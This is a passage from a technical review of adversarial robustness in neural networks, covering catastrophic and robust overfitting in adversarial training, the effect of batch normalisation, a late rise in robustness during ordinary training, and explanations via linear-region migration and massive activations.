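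The measure can mislead because it grows with the size of the gradient and is exactly zero when the gradient vanishes, so a masked gradient gives the same value as a perfect attack. A more decisive test would run a much stronger attack, such as AutoAttack, on the training images at late checkpoints. If most of them are misclassified, the training attack has been failing. If they are still classified correctly but attacked test images are not, the network has overfitted.

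### Do the patterns appear at small radii?

Catastrophic overfitting depends strongly on the radius, because a larger box gives the gradient more room to change. Consider one ReLU unit that multiplies a patch of the image, z, by weights w and switches on when the sum is positive. Random noise of up to ε per pixel value flips the unit with probability at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(w\cdot z)^2}{2\varepsilon^2\,\|w\|_2^2}\right)$$

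where $w\cdot z$ is the weighted sum and $\|w\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the weights. If this bound is 13.5% at a radius of 8/255, it is 0.03% at 4/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the bound to prove that very wide one-layer networks start training with high gradient alignment when the radius is small. Training can still change the weights enough to undo this, as it did in the four-filter network.

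In the experiments, the choice of attack made little difference for CIFAR-10 models trained and tested at radii up to 6/255, or for SVHN models up to 4/255. Above those radii, the results differed more between methods. The table gives average robust accuracy over five runs on CIFAR-10.

| Training attack | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
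| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

A random start only raised the radius above which training collapsed from 6/255 to 9/255. Two-step PGD also collapsed in some runs at 16/255, so catastrophic overfitting isn't limited to one-step attacks. *SORA* (2026) likewise describes it as more common in one-step training but not exclusive to it.

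On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but FGSM with a random start collapsed to 0.1% robust accuracy at 6/255. This is the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. These were single runs, so the exact threshold on ImageNet is uncertain.

The starting weights also matter. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took a Swin transformer, an image network already trained adversarially on ImageNet at 4/255, and continued training it with FGSM on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 object categories. When they updated all the weights, catastrophic overfitting occurred at 12/255 but not at 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the same dataset overfitted catastrophically at 8/255, but it has a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier training.

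At 12/255, the best checkpoint from FGSM training reached 37.67% robust accuracy under PGD-10, only 3.2 points below the best from PGD training. The collapse that followed was visible only in the curve over epochs. At 16/255, the gap between the best checkpoints widened to 10 points.

When Zhao and Bagchi updated only the final layer, FGSM training never collapsed, even at 32/255. They suggest that freezing the other layers stops the network from developing the features that cause the collapse. At 32/255, however, the FGSM model had only 5.01% robust accuracy, compared with 10.88% for the PGD model. A weak training attack can therefore reduce robustness without a sudden collapse in the curve.

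Robust overfitting also weakens at smaller radii but does not seem to vanish. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared CIFAR-10 models trained at 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. The late fall in test robustness was relatively mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger radii. The paper looks for the cause in the features that networks learn for each class.

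These are the radii used in training, and the evaluators attacked each model at the same radius it was trained on. The smallest radius in these experiments is 1/255, so the results don't show what happens when a model is trained at the radii evaluators use for ordinary ImageNet models, which are fractions of a grey level.

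## What do the curves show when a model is trained on ordinary data?

Ordinary training lowers the loss on unaltered images, so it does not directly reward robustness. Studies that measured robustness during such training have reported trends that seem to conflict. Benz and colleagues saw a sign of robustness fade as training went on, and concluded that networks learn robust features first and fragile ones later. Humayun and colleagues saw robust accuracy rise long after clean accuracy had levelled off, and called this delayed robustness.

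### Robust and fragile features

Benz and colleagues treat a classifier as a set of features, following earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, which means that the average of $y\,f(x)$ is positive. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

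$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in S(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this condition is fragile, or "non-robust" in their terms.

Suppose two features are weighted sums of pixel values, and $y\,f(x)$ averages 0.3 for both. One uses 100 pixel values with weights of size 0.1. At a radius of 2/255, an attacker can lower its average by 100 × 0.1 × 2/255 = 0.08, to 0.22, which is still positive. The other uses all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image with weights of size 0.02, and the attacker can lower its average by 0.48, to −0.18. Both features help equally on clean images, so ordinary training does not favor the robust one.

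Robust accuracy depends on both how much a network has learned and how robust its features are. To isolate feature robustness, Benz and colleagues measured gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between loss gradients at nearby points, in this case an image and a copy with added random noise of standard deviation 0.01.

They tracked the similarity, clean accuracy and robust accuracy throughout the training of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10. They measured robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, using ten steps of PGD and perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 0.25. This limit allows every perturbation with an L-infinity norm of up to 1.15/255, as well as larger changes to fewer pixel values.

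In ordinary training the similarity fell as training went on, and it also fell when FGSM or PGD perturbations replaced the random noise. In adversarial training it stayed close to 1. When ordinary training included a penalty for low similarity, robust accuracy rose by a large margin and clean accuracy barely changed, which is good evidence that the similarity matters for robustness.

Similarity can fall without robust accuracy falling, because the cosine doesn't measure the size of the gradient, which affects the flip radius. If margins grow faster than gradients, images become harder to break even as the similarity drops.

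### An experiment with conflicting labels

Benz and colleagues tested the order of learning more directly with a training set in which robust and non-robust features indicate different classes. They started with images whose robust features indicate one class. They then perturbed each image so that an ordinary network classified it as the previous class in the list, and labeled it as that previous class.

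A CIFAR-10 training image might look like a deer, carry a faint pattern typical of cats, and have the label "cat", the class listed just before deer. A network can fit this label by learning that deer-like shapes mean "cat" or that the faint pattern does. When shown an ordinary photograph of a deer, the network answers "cat" if it relies on robust features such as shape, and "deer" if it relies on fragile ones such as faint patterns.

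With batch normalisation, the share of answers that followed the robust features climbed to about 80% within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The share that followed the fragile features rose slowly and eventually overtook it. Without batch normalisation, the network's answers followed only the robust features throughout.

Training on a dataset with only fragile features gave a matching result. A network without batch normalisation never got above chance accuracy (10%), while a network with it began to learn after about 25 epochs. So the switch from robust to fragile features is much better established for networks with batch normalisation than for those without.

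The sharp drop may also be particular to this dataset, which makes the network rely on either fragile or robust features. In ordinary data both predict the same label, so a network can learn fragile features without losing robust ones.

Benz and colleagues, also working with natural images, computed perturbations on a ResNet18 at various epochs and tried them on five other networks. Perturbations from an early epoch worked best, and later ones worked gradually less well. The researchers take this as a sign that the early network relied more on robust features, which different networks tend to share.

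Theory gives some support to the idea that ordinary training favours fragile features. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, for a certain kind of structured data, ordinary training reaches good clean accuracy but poor robust accuracy because the network mainly learns fragile features. The theorem applies after a number of training steps that grows polynomially with the input dimension, and it doesn't cover much longer training.

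### What batch normalisation does

Let h be a unit's weighted sum for one image, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of that sum over the current batch. Batch normalisation replaces h with

$$\tilde h = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta$$

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are numbers that the network learns. Designers use it because it makes training faster and less sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

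Suppose a ReLU unit's sums for three images are 5, 6 and 7. The unit is on for all three, and a small perturbation can't switch it off. Batch normalisation with γ = 1 and β = 0 turns the sums into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the unit is now off for the first image, at its switching point for the second and on for the third. Humayun and colleagues cite a proof that batch normalisation moves these switching points as close to the training data as possible. More units then switch inside a small box around each image, so the gradient changes more from point to point.

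This fits the curves of Benz and colleagues. Throughout ordinary training, the network with batch normalisation had much lower gradient similarity and lower robust accuracy than the one without. When they trained only on adversarially perturbed images, batch normalisation affected neither measure.

Galloway and colleagues measured only finished models, but they trained the same eight-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 for two different lengths of time. The table gives its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 0.03 on normalised pixels. These ranged from about −2 to 2, so the radius is equivalent to about 1.9/255 on the 0 to 1 scale.

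| Training | Batch normalisation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Survival rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 epochs | No | 87.9% | 52.9% | 60% |
| 150 epochs | Yes | 88.7% | 35.7% | 40% |
| Up to 350 epochs | No | 89.3% | 55.6% | 62% |
| Up to 350 epochs | Yes | 90.5% | 40.6% | 45% |

Batch normalisation reduced robust accuracy by 15 to 17 points in both the shorter and longer runs. The longer runs ended slightly more robust, whereas a steady decline would have left them less robust. But they also used a different learning-rate schedule, so this is weak evidence about the effect of training time.

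A one-step attack would wrongly suggest that batch normalisation improves robustness. Under FGSM at 4/255, Benz and colleagues' VGG16 on CIFAR-10 kept 23.26% accuracy without batch normalisation and 51.28% with it, but PGD broke the normalised network more often than the unnormalised one. FGSM relies on the gradient staying the same across the L-infinity box, and batch normalisation makes the gradient vary more.

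### Grokking

Delayed robustness takes its name and framing from grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly early on but does badly on test data until its test accuracy jumps much later.

The standard example of grokking is addition modulo a prime, which works like addition on a clock face. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network got every training pair right long before it could add the other pairs. They also reproduced grokking on MNIST, using an earlier method that starts the network with unusually large weights.

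*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) measures the delay as

$$\Delta T = T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{train}}$$

where $T_{\text{train}}$ is the first step at which training accuracy reaches 99% and $T_{\text{grok}}$ is the first step at which test accuracy does. A run that never gets there within its budget of steps counts as "did not grok".

Grokking seems to need special conditions. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe its standard form in realistic settings had so far failed, and that test accuracy usually follows training accuracy closely. Humayun and colleagues tested whether accuracy on adversarially perturbed test images might show grokking when accuracy on the original test images doesn't.

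Delayed robustness is a gap between clean test accuracy and robust accuracy, whereas grokking is a gap between training and test accuracy. The 99% threshold used for grokking doesn't carry over, since many networks never reach 99% even on clean images. One could instead count the steps from when clean accuracy reaches 90% of its final value to when robust accuracy reaches the same level.

### The late rise in robust accuracy

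Humayun and colleagues attacked test images with PGD throughout training, at six radii from 0.03 to 0.20, or about 8 to 51 grey levels. The run mentioned earlier used a ResNet18 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 steps and almost matched clean accuracy by 200,000.

They saw a late rise in several other settings, all without batch normalisation:

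- A fully connected network with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits.
- Small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.
- A ResNet18 on Imagenette.
- A 12-layer GPT that predicts the next character of Shakespeare's text, which they attacked at a radius of 0.03 in the space of its token embeddings.

Most people would have stopped the MNIST run long before the rise began, at about 2,000 epochs. One epoch took five steps with batches of 200 images, and the run lasted 20,000 epochs. The timescale is less extreme on CIFAR-10. Humayun and colleagues compared batch sizes from 64 to 512 for the ResNet18, so 10,000 steps are 13 to 102 epochs and 200,000 steps are 256 to 2,048 epochs.

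Robust accuracy doesn't always rise smoothly. When the MNIST network's starting weights were multiplied by eight to induce ordinary grokking, clean and robust accuracy both rose late, and robust accuracy then went up and down periodically. A few widely spaced checkpoints could easily land on the peaks or troughs of such a curve and misrepresent its trend.

### What speeds up, delays or removes the rise

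Humayun and colleagues also varied the training set-up one factor at a time.

| Change | Data and network | Effect on the late rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | MNIST, fully connected | Earlier |
| Depth from 6 to 12 layers | Shakespeare, GPT | Earlier |
| Width from 20 to 2,000 units | MNIST, fully connected | Earlier |
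| Width from 16 to 64 filters | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | MNIST, fully connected | Earlier |
| Randomly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | MNIST, fully connected | Later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | MNIST, fully connected | Later |
| Adding batch normalisation | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 and a convolutional network | Absent or much later |

Robustness rises earlier in training when the network is larger or there is more data. If the labels are random, more data delays the rise, because the network can only memorise the labels and has more of them to memorise.

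The evidence for several rows is indirect. For width, depth and weight decay on MNIST, Humayun and colleagues plotted local complexity, which counts how many units switch on or off in a tiny neighbourhood of an image. They found that this count falls when robustness rises, but it does not measure robust accuracy. The evidence for the row on the number of training images is stronger, because they also plotted accuracy under attack.

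The batch-size result depends on whether training time is measured in steps or epochs. A step on 512 images processes eight times as much data as a step on 64, so a rise that comes after fewer steps may still come after more epochs.

Their account of weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, is inconsistent. According to the table, it delays the rise, but according to the text, it can make the underlying change happen earlier or later, depending on its strength. According to an appendix, it can also remove part of the change altogether. Weight decay can make finished models much more robust. Galloway and colleagues trained fully connected networks without batch normalisation on MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels. Weight decay raised the networks' accuracy under attack from 53.2% to 87.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points.

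Batch normalisation has the clearest effect. With it, the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 showed no late rise at all.

### Later studies

Fahradyan and colleagues saw the late rise again in 2026, under AutoAttack and at much smaller radii. Their radius for colour images was 0.0025, a twelfth of the smallest that Humayun and colleagues used. They left batch normalisation out of their ResNet18 but kept layer normalisation in their transformers, and the rise still occurred. Layer normalisation uses the mean and spread of a single example's values, rather than those of a whole batch as batch normalisation does.

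Fahradyan and colleagues' replication stayed close to the original training setup. They also used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and no weight decay except in the MNIST network. Their results therefore show that the effect recurs across more architectures and at smaller radii under those conditions, but give little evidence about other ways of training.

They also followed Pythia 1.4B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Its robustness to changes in the token embeddings rose relatively early, without the long delay seen in the smaller networks. They suggest this is because its training set is far larger, which would fit the table's row for training images.

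Robustness does not always rise in long runs. *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with six convolutional and two linear layers on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 steps, or 9,000 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.001. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 declined as training went on.

Robustness improved when a penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each class score with respect to each input value, replaced weight decay. The penalty pushes these derivatives towards zero, so robustness in that run is no longer a by-product of ordinary training.

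The small training set may explain part of the decline, since fewer images delay the rise. But the MNIST network of Humayun and colleagues was also trained on only 1,000 images, and its rise began after 10,000 steps. Walker and colleagues used a different dataset, architecture and level of weight decay, so it's unclear which difference matters. Their result shows that training for thousands of epochs isn't enough by itself to produce the rise.

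### How far the two findings can be reconciled

The table compares Benz and colleagues' standard recipe for CIFAR-10 with the one Humayun and colleagues used for their ResNet18.

| | Benz and colleagues | Humayun and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch normalisation | With and without | Without, except as a comparison |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | Adam |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | None |
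| Length | 300 epochs, about 117,000 steps | About 200,000 steps |
| Perturbation limit during training | Euclidean length of 0.25 | L-infinity radius of 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Main evidence | Gradient similarity | Robust accuracy |

The two groups tracked different quantities, which explains part of the conflict. Gradient similarity can fall while robust accuracy rises, so both curves could be right even for the same network.

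Batch normalisation accounts for more of the difference between the two groups' results. Both groups found that it makes ordinary networks less robust. Humayun and colleagues saw the late rise vanish when they added it, and Benz and colleagues' clearest evidence for a shift towards fragile features comes from networks that had it. Without it, Benz and colleagues' network kept relying on robust features even when the labels favoured neither kind. But gradient similarity still declined without batch normalisation, though from a higher level, so batch normalisation doesn't explain the whole difference.

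Normalisation in general can't be what prevents the late rise in robustness, because the transformers of Fahradyan and colleagues have layer normalisation and still show the rise. Layer normalisation does lower robustness, as batch normalisation does. Benz and colleagues found that, under PGD with a Euclidean limit of 0.25, a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 kept 29.24% accuracy without normalisation, 9.15% with batch normalisation and 7.24% with layer normalisation.

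Training length explains less than it seems to. Humayun and colleagues' ResNet18 began to gain robustness after 10,000 steps, which is about 26 epochs at the batch size of 128 that Benz and colleagues used. A run of 117,000 steps should have been long enough to show the start of such a rise, though not its end. The comparison is rough because Adam and SGD steps don't move the weights equally far.

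The effect of the optimiser is largely untested. Humayun and colleagues saw the late rise in robust accuracy with Adam and left SGD to future work. Benz and colleagues compared several optimisers and levels of weight decay and found that none of them changed gradient similarity much, but they were not looking for a late rise in robust accuracy. Training one network with Adam and with SGD, each with and without weight decay, and attacking every checkpoint at the same radii would separate the effects of optimiser and weight decay.

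The radius is harder to account for. A network that nearly keeps its clean accuracy at 0.03 must also nearly keep it at 1/255, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. The CIFAR-10 networks that Benz and colleagues trained without batch normalisation kept only 49% to 70% at 1/255. At 8/255, even the best adversarially trained model on the RobustBench leaderboard loses 20 points of accuracy. If Humayun and colleagues' figures are right, long enough ordinary training produced a smaller gap than that between clean and adversarial accuracy.

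If Humayun and colleagues ran their attack on pixels normalised in the same way as those of Galloway and colleagues, a radius of 0.03 would correspond to about 1.9/255, which would make their claim less extreme. But Galloway and colleagues' VGG network without batch normalisation lost more than 30 points at that radius, even after the longer training run, so removing batch normalisation is not enough to produce a network like the one Humayun and colleagues describe. The remaining possible explanations are the optimiser, the lack of weight decay, the extra training and a failure of the attack.

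## Is the late rise in robustness real, and what causes it?

The first explanation to rule out is a failing attack, because then there would be no real rise to explain. Humayun and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 200,000 steps without weight decay. Under those conditions, a network's scores may grow until PGD on cross-entropy weakens, which would produce a false rise in measured robustness.

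### Could growing scores weaken the attack?

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, studied networks trained long after they fit their training data. One network with two hidden layers learned to add numbers modulo 113, using cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. After it reached 100% training accuracy, its weight updates increasingly pointed along the weights themselves, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. Such updates enlarge the weights and the output scores but don't change any prediction.

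The scores grow faster than the weights. In a ReLU network with K layers and no bias terms (constants added to a unit's weighted sum), multiplying every weight by c gives

$$f(c\theta,\, x) = c^K f(\theta,\, x)$$

where f is the list of scores. With four layers, weights that are 14% larger turn a margin of 10 into a margin of 17, which is about where 32-bit arithmetic loses the correct class's term in the gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this rounding error softmax collapse. In their runs, test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began, and the collapse came earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic.

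Prieto and colleagues ran their experiments on training, but the gradient that PGD follows passes through the same softmax. Applying their finding to the late rise in robustness is an inference. They themselves connect the late rise to a real change in the network, described below.

There is direct evidence that the problem affects attacks on ordinary models. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that losses that round to zero mask the gradients of many conventionally trained networks. On a CIFAR-10 network at 4/255, correcting for this lowered accuracy under attack by the following amounts:

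| Training | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With weight decay | 4.48 points | 0.19 points |
| Without regularisation | 8.71 points | 0.87 points |

The effect is larger without weight decay, as the inference requires, but under PGD it is still less than one point, far too small to produce the rise that Humayun and colleagues saw. However, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually have little accuracy left under PGD at 4/255, so the correction could remove little. A run of 200,000 steps may also inflate the scores much more.

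PGD is less likely to stall completely than partially. The wrong classes' terms stay nonzero until the margin reaches 87 or more, and the training gradient shrinks at the same rate as the attack gradient. These runs use Adam, which rescales small gradients but also adds a small constant, usually 10^−8, that cancels the rescaling once gradients fall well below it. Since e^−18 is about 10^−8, score growth should slow down soon after the margin passes 18. Prieto and colleagues found that this constant sometimes stopped learning altogether. At such margins, PGD would still move, but in a poor direction.

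### The handwritten-digit networks are a partial exception

Fahradyan and colleagues, who copied the 2024 set-up, report that its fully connected MNIST networks were trained on squared error. This loss compares the scores with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so overshooting a target increases the loss. Prieto and colleagues say this is why squared error doesn't drive scores up without limit.

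A network that fits these targets exactly has a margin of 1. With ten classes, the softmax then gives the correct class a probability of only 0.23, so the cross-entropy gradient is far too large to round to zero. Saturation therefore can't explain a late rise on MNIST if the attack used cross-entropy.

If the attack maximized the squared error instead, it would have a different weakness. When the correct class scores 1.01, just above its target of 1, raising that score further increases the loss, so PGD might push the image deeper into the correct class. Switching the attack to the margin or the DLR removes this problem too.

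### The 2024 attack settings

Humayun and colleagues used a fixed step of 0.0156, which limits the attack's reach at large radii. The table shows how many steps a pixel value needs to get from the centre of the box to its edge, and to cross the whole box, as it may have to from a random start.

| Radius | Step as a share of the radius | Steps from centre to side | Steps to cross the box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
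| 0.03 | 52% | 2 | 4 |
| 0.06 | 26% | 4 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 16% | 7 | 13 |
| 0.13 | 12% | 9 | 17 |
| 0.16 | 10% | 11 | 21 |
| 0.20 | 8% | 13 | 26 |

On every dataset except MNIST, the attack took ten steps. From a random start, that is enough to cross the whole box only at radii 0.03 and 0.06. From the centre, ten steps cannot reach the edge of the box at 0.16 or 0.20, so the search follows the same path at both radii. The two curves would then coincide, although the larger radius should give the lower one. On MNIST the attack took 100 steps, enough to cross even the widest box almost four times.

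These settings make the curves at large radii too high, but they don't explain a rise, because PGD could move the same total distance at every checkpoint. They also don't explain the result at 0.03, where ten steps can cover more than twice the width of the box. The step there is about half the radius, so PGD could miss errors between its stopping points. Running it with more restarts and a smaller step would show how many it missed.

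Humayun and colleagues also ran AutoAttack in one setting and saw robustness to it increase. Clean test accuracy was rising late in that run too, so some of the gain may come from the network classifying more unperturbed images correctly.

### The repeat with AutoAttack

Fahradyan and colleagues used AutoAttack throughout to rule out gradient masking. They saw robust accuracy rise late in training in a fully connected network with residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output) on MNIST, a ResNet18 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a larger vision transformer on Imagenette, and a small GPT on Shakespeare. It also rose in the Pythia language models, but earlier in training.

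Their version of AutoAttack is much lighter than the standard one.

| Component | Standard AutoAttack | Fahradyan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 100 steps, one run | 10 steps, 5 restarts |
| Auto-PGD on DLR | 100 steps for each of nine target classes | 10 steps, 5 restarts |
| FAB | 100 steps for each of nine target classes | 10 steps, 5 restarts |
| Square Attack | 5,000 tries | 2,000 tries, images only |
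| Gradient-based steps in total | 1,900 | 150 |

Even the light version tests the saturation account well, because growing scores don't affect the DLR loss. If large scores had caused the entire rise, the rise should have disappeared under this attack. Square Attack adds a gradient-free check on images, but every component used on the GPT and Pythia models relies on gradients, so other kinds of gradient masking remain possible there.

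The light version is less reliable for measuring the level of robustness. On the ImageNet encoders of Huang and colleagues, 100 steps of PGD broke many more images than ten steps did, even at a radius below one grey level. Auto-PGD also begins with steps as wide as the whole box, so ten steps leave it little time to refine a promising point. The curves may therefore be several points too high. This would create a false rise only if ten steps missed a growing share of adversarial examples as training went on. Rerunning the attack with 100 steps on a few early and late checkpoints would test that.

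The radius matters as much as the attack. Fahradyan and colleagues confirmed a rise in robustness at 0.0025 on colour images, but their small vision transformer still changed about 60% of its predictions under attack after training. By contrast, the ResNet18 in the 2024 result nearly kept its clean accuracy at 0.03, a radius twelve times larger. The comparison is loose because the architectures differ, but the evidence for a real late rise at very small radii is much stronger than the evidence for near-complete robustness at 8/255 from ordinary training.

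### Region migration

Humayun and colleagues explain the rise through the geometry of ReLU networks. Such a network divides the space of possible images into regions, and each region has its own linear function from the input to the scores. At the boundaries between regions, some unit switches on or off.

They compute local complexity, their count of the units that switch near an image, as follows:

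1. Choose P random directions at right angles to one another, and take the points at distance r from the image along each direction, both forwards and backwards. This gives 2P points.
2. Feed the points through the first layer and count the units that are on for some points and off for others.
3. Pass the points on to the next layer, count again, and add up the counts over all layers.

In the two-input example from earlier, the only ReLU unit switches at v = 0.04. With r = 0.05 and the two directions u and v, the unit is on at (0, 0.05) and off at the other three points, so the count is 1. With r = 0.03, the unit is off at all four points, so the count is 0.

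For most networks, Humayun and colleagues used 25 directions and a distance of 0.005. They checked the count against an exact but slower method on a small MNIST network, and both measures fell, rose and fell again over training. The same three phases appeared in most of their runs:

- A first fall soon after training starts, which some starting weights remove.
- A rise, which generally lasts until the network fits its training data.
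- A second fall, which came before robust accuracy began to rise.

During the second fall, the boundaries move away from the data and towards the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, a movement called region migration. In an MNIST run with enlarged starting weights, the researchers counted the regions in four squares of equal size late in training. Two squares near the decision boundary had 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two farther away had 33,273 and 32,018.

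Region migration is also evidence that the late rise in robustness isn't purely an artefact of the attack. The region count depends only on the weights and inputs, not on the loss, labels or attack. In a network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant doesn't switch any unit on or off, so growing scores alone can't reduce the count. Something else in the network must be changing at about the time measured robustness rises.

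### Fewer regions do not guarantee robustness

A network that is linear around an image can still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. It has no units that switch, so its local complexity is zero everywhere, yet it misclassified nearly every image under FGSM. Low local complexity makes the linear estimate of the flip radius more accurate, but it doesn't make the estimate larger.

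The count also covers only a tiny neighbourhood. On a CIFAR-10 image, moving a distance of 0.005 in a random direction changes a typical pixel value by about a fortieth of a grey level. A corner of the L-infinity box of radius 0.03 is about 330 times as far away, so many units could change state between the image and that corner without affecting the count.

In one 2024 experiment, Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to a CIFAR-10 network. The count eventually fell, though it stayed higher than without normalisation, and robust accuracy did not rise. So a fall in the count is not enough by itself to raise robust accuracy.

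Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, supply a theoretical link. They define local complexity slightly differently, as the average density of switching boundaries near the data when random noise shifts every unit's bias. They compare it with the total variation (TV), the average length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. Leaving out correction terms, which are often small, their result is

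$$\text{TV} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\max_l C_l}{K\,c}\;\text{LC}$$

where LC is local complexity, K is the number of layers, c is a constant that depends on the noise, and $C_l$ is the most that the layers after layer l can stretch a small change. If LC falls and the $C_l$ stay the same, the ceiling on the average gradient falls too. For a network with a single input and a single output, they also prove that a low enough total variation rules out adversarial examples around a point with a given margin.

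The upper bound is useful only if the $C_l$ don't grow too much, and in long training without weight decay they may well grow with the scores. Patel and Montúfar acknowledge that the bound may not fully explain what happens during training, because changes in the $C_l$ complicate the relation. Total variation also grows with the scale of the scores, but that scale doesn't affect how easily a perturbation can change an image's predicted class.

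A repeat of the MNIST experiment used a four-layer network with 200 units per layer, 1,000 training images and starting weights twice the usual size. Local complexity and total variation both dropped late in training as robustness rose. This confirms that the quantities move together, at least in small networks with enlarged starting weights.

### Why so late?

Humayun and colleagues say they don't know why the regions migrate so long after the network has fitted its data. Two candidate explanations come from theory.

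Patel and Montúfar borrow an explanation from work on grokking by Lyu and colleagues. Early in training, the weights stay close to their starting values and the regions hardly move. Later, weight decay draws the network towards solutions with small weights, which have low local complexity. Their bound on complexity in this late phase shrinks as weight decay gets stronger, and in their experiments stronger weight decay usually led to lower complexity. But the 2024 CIFAR-10 networks were trained without weight decay, so this argument can't explain their late rise in robustness. On MNIST, stronger weight decay also delayed region migration.

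The other explanation does not require weight decay. Lyu and Li proved in 2020 that gradient descent keeps increasing the margin relative to the size of the weights after the network classifies every training image correctly. Their proof covers cross-entropy loss and networks whose scores scale with their weights as in the formula above. A wider relative margin can mean a larger flip radius, and Prieto and colleagues connect the late rise to this result. The relative margin grows slowly because the loss driving its growth shrinks exponentially.

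This fits the CIFAR-10 runs better, although they used Adam and the proof covers plain gradient descent. It doesn't fit the MNIST networks trained on squared error. Prieto and colleagues add that rounding errors can cut the process short. Score growth can therefore stop a real improvement in the network, and it can also make robustness appear to improve under a cross-entropy attack when it hasn't.

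### Massive activations

Fahradyan and colleagues propose a mechanism for region migration itself, involving massive activations, which are a handful of values inside a network that grow hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Earlier researchers described them in large language models. Fahradyan and colleagues found them in every architecture they trained, with sizes of about 15,000 in a ResNet18, 6,000 in the small GPT and 2,000 in a vision transformer. Residual connections carry them from the early layers through most of the network.

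Their argument starts from the distance between a layer's input x and the boundary where one unit switches:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{|w\cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_2}$$

Here w is the unit's list of weights and b is its bias. Suppose w is (0.6, 0.8), b is 0 and x is (1, −0.7). The weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.56 = 0.04, and w has length 1, so the distance is 0.04 and a small change to x can switch the unit. If the first value of x grows to 100, the distance becomes 60 − 0.56 = 59.44. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that if one value dominates the others and every unit in the layer puts enough weight on it, making that value large enough pushes x any desired distance from the boundaries of all the units.

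Extending this to a whole network takes stronger assumptions. A change to the image can grow by a factor of up to 1 + α in each residual layer, where α is the largest factor by which any layer's weights can stretch a vector. With α = 1, the tenth layer needs 2^9 = 512 times the distance that the first layer needs. The theorem also assumes that the massive value is in the network's input, whereas pixel values never exceed 1 and the massive values appear only after the first layers. The proof covers fully connected networks with residual connections, but not attention or normalisation, which the transformers in the experiments have. A large distance, like low local complexity in general, makes the network linear near the image but doesn't make its gradient small.

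To test the mechanism, the researchers set the largest activations of fully trained networks to zero and measured consistency, the share of predictions that the attack leaves unchanged. As a control, they set the same number of randomly chosen activations to zero.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
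| ViT Tiny | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
| Pythia 160M | Largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

In all three networks, removing the largest activations raised local complexity and lowered consistency, while removing random ones had almost no effect. This intervention is stronger evidence than two curves that move together. It shows that the finished networks depend on their largest activations to keep switching boundaries away from the data.

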